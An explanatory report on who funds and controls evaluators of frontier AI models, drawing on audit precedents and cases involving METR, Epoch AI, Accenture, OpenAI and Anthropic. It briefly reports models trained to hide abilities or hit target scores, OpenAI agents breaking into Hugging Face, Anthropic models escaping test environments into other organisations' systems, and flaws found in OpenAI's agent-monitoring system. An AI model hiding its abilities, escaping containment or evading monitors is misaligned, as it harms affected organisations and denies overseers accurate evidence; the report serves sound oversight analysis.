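Sharing saves a smaller proportion of the cost when developers release models often, because each release needs its own test. The proportion is larger when methods soon need replacing, because five developers working separately would each have to pay for every replacement. Frontier developers release models often, and tests soon become too easy for those models, so a government would need to know how much its methods cost and how long they stay useful before it could estimate the saving.

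Sharing a single method would also expose every developer to its flaws. But the developers could share two methods and test every model with both. If each method costs 10 and each test costs 3, the total would be 2 × 10 + 5 × 2 × 3 = 50. This is still less than 65, and each model would go through two different tests instead of one.

If taxpayers or a common fund paid only for the shared methods, their share of the cost would be 10 out of 25 when methods are expensive and tests are cheap, but only 3 out of 53 when methods are cheap and tests are expensive. In the second case, choosing between a tax and a levy to fund the methods would matter much less than deciding who runs the individual tests.

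### Why some knowledge stays secret

These savings are possible only if whoever develops a method can share it, and some results are information hazards. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Public vs Private Bodies* that testing highly capable models for flaws may reveal ways to misuse them for cyberattacks or weapons. Reflection's list of 14 requirements has a similar problem. It describes what a working plan contains, which would help another developer but also somebody trying to write such a plan, so the part of a study that is easiest to reuse can be the most dangerous to publish.

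Researchers can reduce this danger by how they design a study. The Active Site trial used a harmless virus, which made the work safer to carry out and report, but the results are weaker evidence about dangerous viruses. Active Site notes that the virus it used is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

Published tests can also leak into training data, and a model that has memorised the answers could cause a false alarm. Failing to detect a dangerous ability is a worse error. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* cites evidence that developers can train models to hide particular abilities or aim for particular scores. A developer that knew the questions could do this more precisely, so publishing a question set makes it less useful. A laboratory trial is less vulnerable because participants still have to do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive.

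Developers also guard trade secrets, especially before a release, when a test could show competitors what a new model can do. Stein and colleagues observe that the companies that learn most from their inside access may have no incentive to share what they learn. Their examples are oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal. By contrast, telecommunications companies shared technical information when doing so helped their business. Similarly, AI developers will probably share software that makes testing cheaper more readily than findings that could delay a launch.

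Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer is withholding a result because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* suggests that governments could require developers to publish a report with sensitive details removed and give public bodies a fuller one. Officials could then check whether the developer had good reasons for removing those details.

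### Sharing within a closed group

When publishing a test openly would be dangerous, developers and governments can share it within a closed group. Economists call this kind of resource a club good, because one member's use leaves it available to the others but outsiders can't use it.

If four of the five developers shared the method that costs 10 and the fifth had to develop its own, the total cost would rise from 25 to 35. The extra expense would matter less than the risk that the excluded developer would make a poor test, or none, and release a dangerous model.

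Whoever holds the material decides who can join the group, unless a law or contract provides otherwise. Developers that controlled the group through an industry body could exclude a new competitor or charge it a high price. A government might favour domestic companies and allied countries. A fund financed by a compulsory levy would find it harder to turn away a developer that had contributed, although the fund could still require the developer to have good security.

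Keeping the group small is legitimate because each new member makes a leak more likely. If each member had an independent 2% chance of leaking the test in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 10% for a group of five and about 33% for a group of twenty. The group therefore needs an admission rule that weighs this risk against the danger of leaving a developer without the test.

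A single institution could instead keep the questions and run the test on everybody's models. Each developer would learn its own results and the public could see a summary, but nobody else would need the questions. But developers would have to give this institution access to unreleased models. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* raises a similar possibility, in which government institutes in countries where frontier developers are based would develop and run highly critical tests for other countries' institutes. Those other countries would then have to trust a foreign government's account of its own companies' models.

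### Matching the work to the organisation

Stein and colleagues studied nine existing inspection and audit systems for guidance, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They divide an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. A method can often be used for many AI models, whereas the evidence collected mostly concerns one. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved throughout. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee them.

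The first step in their three-step procedure is to judge how critical the audit is. It is more critical if a failure could seriously harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, a company's claims are expensive to check, or the work involves sensitive information. Critical audits should go to a public body or an auditor it appoints. For less critical audits, the second step is to consider efficiency, meaning who already has the staff, expertise and access or could build them most easily. The third step is to choose the type of auditor that fits these needs.

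Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that, for AI, public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could do routine benchmarking and review companies' management and most of their security. Stein and colleagues also want public bodies to have access to what developers and private auditors learn.

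Their evidence shows how governments have divided the work, but not whether those arrangements are effective. They score each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as uncertainty and potential harm. Accounting averages 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, but AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. That range includes industries with very different arrangements, so the result is inconclusive for AI as a whole, and the procedure is more useful for comparing particular AI tests.

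*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* adapts this procedure to developing tests and weighs the strengths and weaknesses of its four approaches. A government institute working alone protects secrets and stays independent of developers, but it is expensive and does little to build up outside evaluators. Bringing in contractors adds specialist knowledge but requires more coordination. Grants to third parties let several teams try unusual ideas and repeat one another's work, but the public body has less control over quality. AI companies have the expertise and can work cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest.

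The paper refers to nine criteria for choosing between these approaches but numbers only eight in the section that explains them, four about the risk and four about the method. The table applies them to two tests. In the bioweapons test, experts with extensive access to the model try to get detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. In the coding test, the model fixes ordinary software bugs and a program checks whether the fixes work.

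| Criterion | Bioweapons test | Routine coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare, and partly inside government | Common among software engineers |
| Sensitive information | May include classified material | Little or none |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | Usually low |
| Incentive to prevent harm | Weak for developers, because most victims would be outsiders | Stronger, because customers notice bad code |
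| Access to the model | Extensive | Ordinary user access |
| Cost | High | Low |
| Expertise in the method | High, because testers must adapt to the model | Modest |
| Ease of checking the test | Low, because few people may see it | High, because others can rerun it |

The paper first uses the criteria to identify who is capable of developing a test. It then considers which of them would be fastest, which are independent enough given the danger, and whether a public body could detect a faulty test. For the bioweapons test, it concludes that government institutes and related public bodies are capable and suitable. The paper doesn't work through a coding test, but the same criteria favour a company or private evaluator, since others could easily check the work.

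A trial of whether AI helps novices use unclassified information falls between the two. For such trials, the paper recommends that public bodies fund several third parties, and possibly require AI companies to develop some tests that others can verify. The Active Site trial resembles the first part of this recommendation, but was privately funded. The paper expected such studies to be relatively cheap because they involve no lengthy technical process, but the Active Site trial required a year of preparation and a laboratory. METR found that the main obstacle to running more trials was a shortage of skilled staff, especially organisers, rather than a shortage of money. Funding several teams at once might therefore leave them competing for the same few people.

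The right choice can also change with the purpose of the test. If a government started using scores on the coding test as an early warning that a model could carry out cyberattacks, the developer would benefit from a low score. An independent body would then have to choose the questions and keep some of them secret, even though the test had hardly changed.

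## Whether the source of payment changes what evaluators report

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace one whose findings it dislikes. The best evidence on whether this power changes the findings comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues took the choice of auditor away from some factories and measured the effects on audit reports and pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

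### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the factory and the regulator.

The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

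To check the auditors' readings, Duflo and colleagues sent technical staff from engineering colleges on unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Under the usual arrangement, the auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below these "backchecks". In 29% of cases the auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it.

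The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
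- Backcheckers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The new arrangement closed 50% to 70% of the gap between the auditors' readings and the backchecks. False reports of compliance fell from 29% to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for large violations.

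The experiment can't establish which of the four changes caused the effect, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher pay and a bribe as well. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, which would work against the backchecks. An assigned auditor who earns less than the measurements cost will still skip them.

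The researchers also offer some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, though probably not on its own. With the bonus, the best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, but the researchers estimate that an auditor could save about 26,000 rupees by skipping the visits and laboratory tests. Honest work therefore made financial sense only if auditors also feared losing their certificates or future assignments.

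Gujarat already required factories to rotate auditors, the protection against cosy relationships that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for their voluntary fund, but this did not prevent false reporting when each factory chose the next auditor. The factories in the treatment group did not pay for their audits, since the researchers had raised the money. The experiment therefore supports having someone other than the company choose the evaluator and control its pay, and checking the evaluator's work. It gives no reason to prefer a levy to taxes as the source of the money.

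### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by American mortgages, which later lost much of their value. Critics blamed the agencies' wish to keep their clients. A more innocent explanation is that the agencies, like many investors, underestimated how far house prices could fall.

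Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help separate these explanations. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency that judged the same kind of security, built from pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades. A shared mistake about house prices would not easily explain why one team was more accurate.

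Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The investor-paid agency may have its own biases, but there is no obvious reason they would be larger in those cases. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised experiment in Gujarat, but they support the same conclusion.

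A 2008 reform shows the limits of changing only how a company pays. Under an agreement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, the credit rating agencies had to charge issuers upfront. An issuer that has already paid can't withhold the fee after seeing a low rating, but it can take its next bond to another agency. An AI developer that pays a fixed fee in advance can likewise take its next model to another evaluator.

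### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, though again the comparisons are not randomised. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review, by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

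| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Reported favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Drew conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 |

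If 40 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 51 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this result as moderate in quality and the evidence for favourable conclusions as low. The result on harms comes from only four papers and is too imprecise to show a difference. It is the least certain result in the table, but also the most relevant here, because dangerous-capability research is about harms too.

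Sponsorship may not have caused the differences. If manufacturers mainly sponsor trials of products they already expect to work, honest trials would still favour their products more often. But this does not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, since a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions.

Lundh and colleagues also checked the studies for common flaws in method. Sponsored studies were no worse on most of them, and did better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). Cochrane concludes that the standard checks miss an industry bias. But sponsored studies could also look this sound if companies simply tested better products, so the lack of visible flaws can't settle the question by itself.

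A sponsor can influence a study without falsifying data. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) says this influence can enter through the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. An AI developer could similarly ask an evaluator to test whether its model helps beginners when the greater danger is that it helps trained biologists. The evaluator's answer could then be accurate and still give readers a false sense of safety.

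The Active Site trial shows why blinding is only a partial defence. Blinding kept the staff who assessed the samples from favouring either group, but it could not keep bias out of the earlier choices of tasks and time limits, which the AI companies' staff helped to make. The design is therefore the first place to look for bias, though there is no evidence that the companies' staff steered the trial towards a reassuring result.

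### METR's refusal of company money

METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds. UK AISI has also given it money, and a small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

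METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. According to NPR, METR weighs the skills a project needs against the potential for bias. Barring anyone with a connection to a developer would be stricter, but it could leave METR without the experts it needs.

METR refuses company money, but it is not small by the standards of its field. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 totaled $13.6 million. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but the increase is large.

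The policy means that donors pay for work that benefits much richer companies. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that METR was also discussing doing evaluation work inside Anthropic at METR's own expense. This arrangement gives METR financial distance from the companies, but it gives up the fairness and accurate pricing that come from making developers pay.

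METR does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers meter use of their models). It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. When METR uses a developer's tokens to test that developer's model, the developer bears part of the cost of its own evaluation. Tokens for METR's other work are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. A fund or government could buy the tokens for this other work at ordinary prices, while developers would have a duty to supply those used to test their own models. This would remove some of the pressure METR has acknowledged to stay on cordial terms with developers.

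### Evaluators that accept fees

Accenture has business with Anthropic beyond the evaluations that Anthropic pays for. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The partnership encourages other businesses to use Anthropic's tools. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation work did not address the potential conflict of interest.

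Staff at a large firm can depend on a client that the firm itself could survive losing. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion, but the partners who handled the Enron account had far more at stake than the firm as a whole. Accenture has thousands of other clients and could survive the loss of Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit could, but the same could be true of the Accenture staff whose careers depend on that relationship.

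Epoch AI is funded by both donations and contracts with AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid and unpaid engagements together, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It looks for projects with public results and full editorial independence, and has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship. These practices help readers spot a conflict of interest, but a developer that disliked a result could still hire a different evaluator next time.

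Some evaluators also answer to investors. Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Fathom has an interest in this argument because it campaigns for licensed evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors did roughly what Freedman describes.

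### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, caused a public dispute in January 2025. Epoch AI had introduced the test in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. It revealed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Some mathematicians who had written problems for the test then complained that they had not known about OpenAI's role.

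OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. A developer with that access could train a model on the answers or concentrate on the kinds of mathematics that the test covers. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

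There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The two tests used different model versions, amounts of computing power and selections of problems, so this result doesn't prove that the original score was wrong. But it does show that Epoch AI was willing to publish a result that was awkward for its funder. The stronger criticism is that the contract delayed disclosure of OpenAI's role and let OpenAI see the answers, even though it had the most to gain from a high score.

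Epoch AI continued to work with OpenAI and disclosed the relationship better. It lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among its work for OpenAI in 2026. It also lists a $70,000 grant in 2025 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving to improve the benchmark. That grant shows that a benchmark can gain other funders after a company has paid to create it, although new funding cannot undo the company's earlier access to answers.

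A developer wants a high score on FrontierMath because it helps sell the model, but a high score on a dangerous-capability test, such as one of weapons knowledge, could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Company money could therefore push evaluators to exaggerate abilities that help sell a model and understate dangerous ones. The effect is harder to predict for cybersecurity, because finding flaws in software is both a selling point and a danger. Readers need to know who paid for a result and what the developer planned to do with it.

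### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that takes no money may still need the developer to let it return. Suppose a paid evaluator makes a profit of 4 on each evaluation and expects five more from the same developer, worth 20 in total. If an unfavourable report raises the chance that the developer never hires the evaluator again by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected 6 in future profit, more than the 4 it earns from the current job. The calculation is the same for an evaluator that charges nothing if each round of access is worth 4 to it in publications, donations and influence.

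Even without threats, an evaluator can feel pressure to please the company that pays it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Assigning evaluators centrally, as in the proposed pooled fund, would reduce this pressure because an unfavourable report would no longer affect the evaluator's chance of getting more work.

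Rules that protect trade secrets could make the dependence worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations rather than only individuals, a small evaluator could have just one developer to work with, and even more reason to avoid offending it.

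Personal and professional ties create another kind of dependence. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that qualified evaluators will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. An evaluation organisation can ask staff with the closest ties to stay out of an assessment, but it can't easily find a team of experts who know nobody in the industry.

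Shares in AI companies give evaluators a more direct financial interest, and its size depends on how concentrated the investment is. If an evaluator owns $200,000 of a developer's shares and publishes a finding that cuts their price by 5%, it loses $10,000. If the $200,000 is instead in a fund with 3% of its money in that developer, it loses only $300. Epoch AI invests some of its own money in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, and says that gains would give it more resources in situations where its work matters most. It would also lose money if it published a finding that damaged the whole industry.

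### A few donors

An organization that replaces company money with donations depends on its donors instead. Epoch AI lists amounts for about $50 million in donations, of which about $47.8 million, or about 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and income from contracts. If Coefficient Giving stopped its support, Epoch AI would have to shrink or find other money quickly.

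The same donors appear elsewhere, as the funding map *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also shows. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are also on the donor lists of METR and Epoch AI. If an evaluator loses one of these donors, its other likely donors may have the same advisers and view its work the same way.

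Donors have less reason than a developer to want a particular model to pass. Their influence is more likely to affect which dangers evaluators study, because researchers propose projects they expect donors to support. Many of these donors give because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator might hesitate to publish evidence that their fears are exaggerated. This would bias its reports towards overstating danger, whereas one would expect developer funding to bias them towards understating it. A government that replaced the donors would have its own political interests.

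Some donors also have investments in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A rule against donations from companies and their employees doesn't exclude investors like him.

The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have similarly questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers any suggestion that Anthropic pays for METR's work, but not the concern about investors. METR itself discloses that it has personal ties to AI companies.

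Ties alone don't show that METR's reports favour Anthropic. Comparing how it treats different companies would be a more direct test. Tom's Guide reports that METR, which documented the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, is investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Readers will be able to compare the two reports for thoroughness and willingness to criticise. The incidents differ, so a milder report on Anthropic wouldn't necessarily be biased, but a failure to ask Anthropic questions that METR had asked OpenAI would be harder to explain.

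### What the September letter requires

More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September 2026 calling for evaluators inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent", The Straits Times reports. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that current models depend on. The letter's minimum conditions rule out company ownership or control, other significant business with the companies, and rewards that depend on findings.

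| Evaluator | Payment from AI companies | Other ties | Outside funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free tokens, model access, shared offices and personal relationships | Many donors, UK AISI and a small European AI Office contract |
| Epoch AI | Contracts with several developers | Investments in AI stocks | Mostly Coefficient Giving |
| Accenture | Direct payment from Anthropic | Joint business group with Anthropic | Its other clients |

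The condition about other business is the hardest one for Accenture to meet, because its joint group with Anthropic looks like significant commercial business. The letter, as reported, does not set a threshold. METR meets the condition more easily, unless free tokens count as business.

The ban on rewards that depend on findings could cover access as well as money, since a developer that renewed an evaluator's access only after a favourable report would be giving it such a reward. But the developer could give another reason for ending the relationship, such as security or a change in research priorities. Without an outside body to decide on renewals, the signatories' condition would be hard to enforce where it matters most.

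### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Gujarat's backcheckers could measure the same pollutants with the same equipment and compare the numbers, but two honest AI evaluators may reach different conclusions because one is better at getting a model to show what it can do. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team could encourage them all to use the same conventional tests, and would penalise an evaluator who found a danger that the others had missed. A fund could avoid this by rewarding evidence that others can reproduce, even if the second team didn't find it on its own.

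AI models are easier to recheck than factory emissions in one respect. Emissions change from day to day, so a backcheck ten days later may get a different reading even if the first was accurate. A developer can save an exact copy of a model and its settings, and a second team can rerun the test months later. This makes backchecks practical for routine tests if developers are required to keep the copy and let the second team use it.

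AI evaluators probably have more to lose from fabricating results than Gujarat's auditors did. Many of them publish their methods and depend on their reputation among researchers, whereas the auditors' reports went to a regulator that barely read them because it assumed they were unreliable. A false-reporting rate as high as 29% would therefore be surprising in AI. Payment is more likely to have subtler effects, such as a narrow question or a gently worded conclusion, and the drug studies are a better guide to those effects than the pollution audits.

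Gujarat's central pool also paid nearly twice the usual price, which gave auditors enough money to do the work. Evaluators of AI models are often short of time as well as money. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, NPR reports, whereas SecureBio got four with OpenAI's Astra model. Changing who pays would not help such an evaluator much unless the new payer could also get it more time.

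Pollution fell in Gujarat because a regulator could punish factories that broke the law. If no authority can delay a dangerous model or require safeguards, a more truthful report may change only what the public knows. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

A government or common fund could run a similar experiment on AI evaluators. It could let developers choose the evaluators for a random half of upcoming evaluations, assign evaluators to the rest, and have separate teams retest saved copies of all the models. If assignment cut false reassurance as much as in Gujarat, from 29% to 6%, about 40 evaluations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 210 in each group. The experiment would need more evaluations than this in practice, because a few dozen organisations would do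 them all and results from the same organisation would tend to be similar.

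## What evaluators may see and publish inside a company

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to evidence and permission to publish. Developers have good reasons to be careful with both. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without paying for the training. Someone who knew how its safeguards worked could defeat them more easily. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, include the weights and the details of safeguards among the things a developer may want to keep private, along with its training methods and data. They add that a developer may keep its data secret to protect itself from copyright claims.

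### What each level of access can establish

The evidence an evaluator can see determines which safety claims it can check.

| Access | Claims an evaluator can check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of a released model | The model refuses certain requests, or can do at least a certain task | Refusals may hide what the model can do |
| Unreleased copies and copies without safeguards | The model's abilities fall below a danger threshold, and the safeguards make a difference | The developer may release a different version |
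| The model's internal workings | The safeguards withstand a more powerful search for weaknesses | The developer must expose some of its most valuable secrets |
| Training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Training did not reward dangerous behaviour, and high scores don't come from memorised answers | The developer may choose which data to share |
| Internal logs and monitoring systems | Models have not misbehaved in the company's own use, and its monitors would notice if they did | There may be too much material to read |
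| Staff interviews and internal messages | The company follows its own safety policy, and the evaluator has asked for the right records | Staff may be afraid to speak |

If a public model doesn't explain how to grow a virus, an evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to or whether its safeguards prevented it. Evaluators can find out by testing a copy without safeguards, and comparing the two copies shows how much the safeguards achieve. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4. But a developer could give evaluators one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest labelling each version with an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators can confirm which one they tested without learning anything about its design.

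Knowing what a model was trained on can change how an evaluator interprets its results. Researchers were impressed when GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the drawing is less impressive given that a public website has a large collection of animals drawn in TikZ, which the model may have seen in training.

Documents and interviews let an evaluator examine a developer's reasoning as well as its model. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this private evidence. For a later review, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated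 R&D" section*. This level of access works well for testing an argument the company has already made, but less well for finding problems the company has overlooked or left out, because the evaluator mostly sees what it knows to ask for.

Not every evaluator needs the deepest access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes producing evidence, for example by trying to break a safeguard, from analysing evidence from others. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills are so different. Specialists who test a company's computer security don't also need to judge the overall risk from its models. A fund or government could therefore give several evaluators narrow access for particular tests, and give one organisation broad access to assess how the results fit together.

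### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what an unpaid reviewer can learn from a short visit. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood took part. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, which is at most 18 person-days.

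The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He added that researchers lack good methods for working out what many AI agents are doing together. Mother Jones treats these limits as a reason to doubt how complete the study was. It is not a neutral observer, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators disclosed the problems themselves.

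Even so, the investigators published an account of how the agents had behaved and cooperated, which made the scale of the incident public. An outside reviewer that OpenAI wasn't paying could therefore publish findings that embarrassed the company. But OpenAI decided whether the reviewers could come and how long they could stay. In July, METR had published an outline of the questions such investigations should answer and the access they might require, but no law obliged OpenAI to follow it.

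METR and Redwood also ran a pilot of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer, at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each organisation sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building.

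The evaluators found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. To do that, evaluators need a right to return, which a single visit does not give them. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found new weaknesses, so both companies had tried this kind of access before their chief executives promised more of it in September.

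### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who would have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says such evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing the models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as their developers intend. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

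Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, separately from Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture. Anthropic says its money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes the investment more broadly as spending on AI safety. Neither description includes the amount that will go towards evaluating Anthropic's models. Even if Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on fees to Accenture, they would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole would not depend on that income, though Faculty might.

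Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a greater concern. Under their December 2025 partnership, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained to use Anthropic's Claude models, and tens of thousands of its developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies also agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that designs new services based on Claude. By September, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

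Accenture therefore has a stake in Claude's reputation that is separate from the evaluation fee. If its evaluators found Claude dangerous, clients might buy fewer of the services Accenture has built around it. A pooled fund that paid the fee would not remove this conflict unless it also chose an evaluator that didn't sell Claude.

Accenture's commercial interest could also make it a more demanding evaluator in some respects, because its staff and clients use Claude and would suffer if the model leaked data or wrote faulty code. But this incentive covers ordinary failures rather than catastrophic ones, as it does for the businesses in Tsoy's model, so Accenture's conflict of interest matters most in dangerous-capability research.

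Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may struggle to meet this standard. Operational dependence is hard to rule out, because a firm that has trained thousands of people to use Claude would find it costly to switch.

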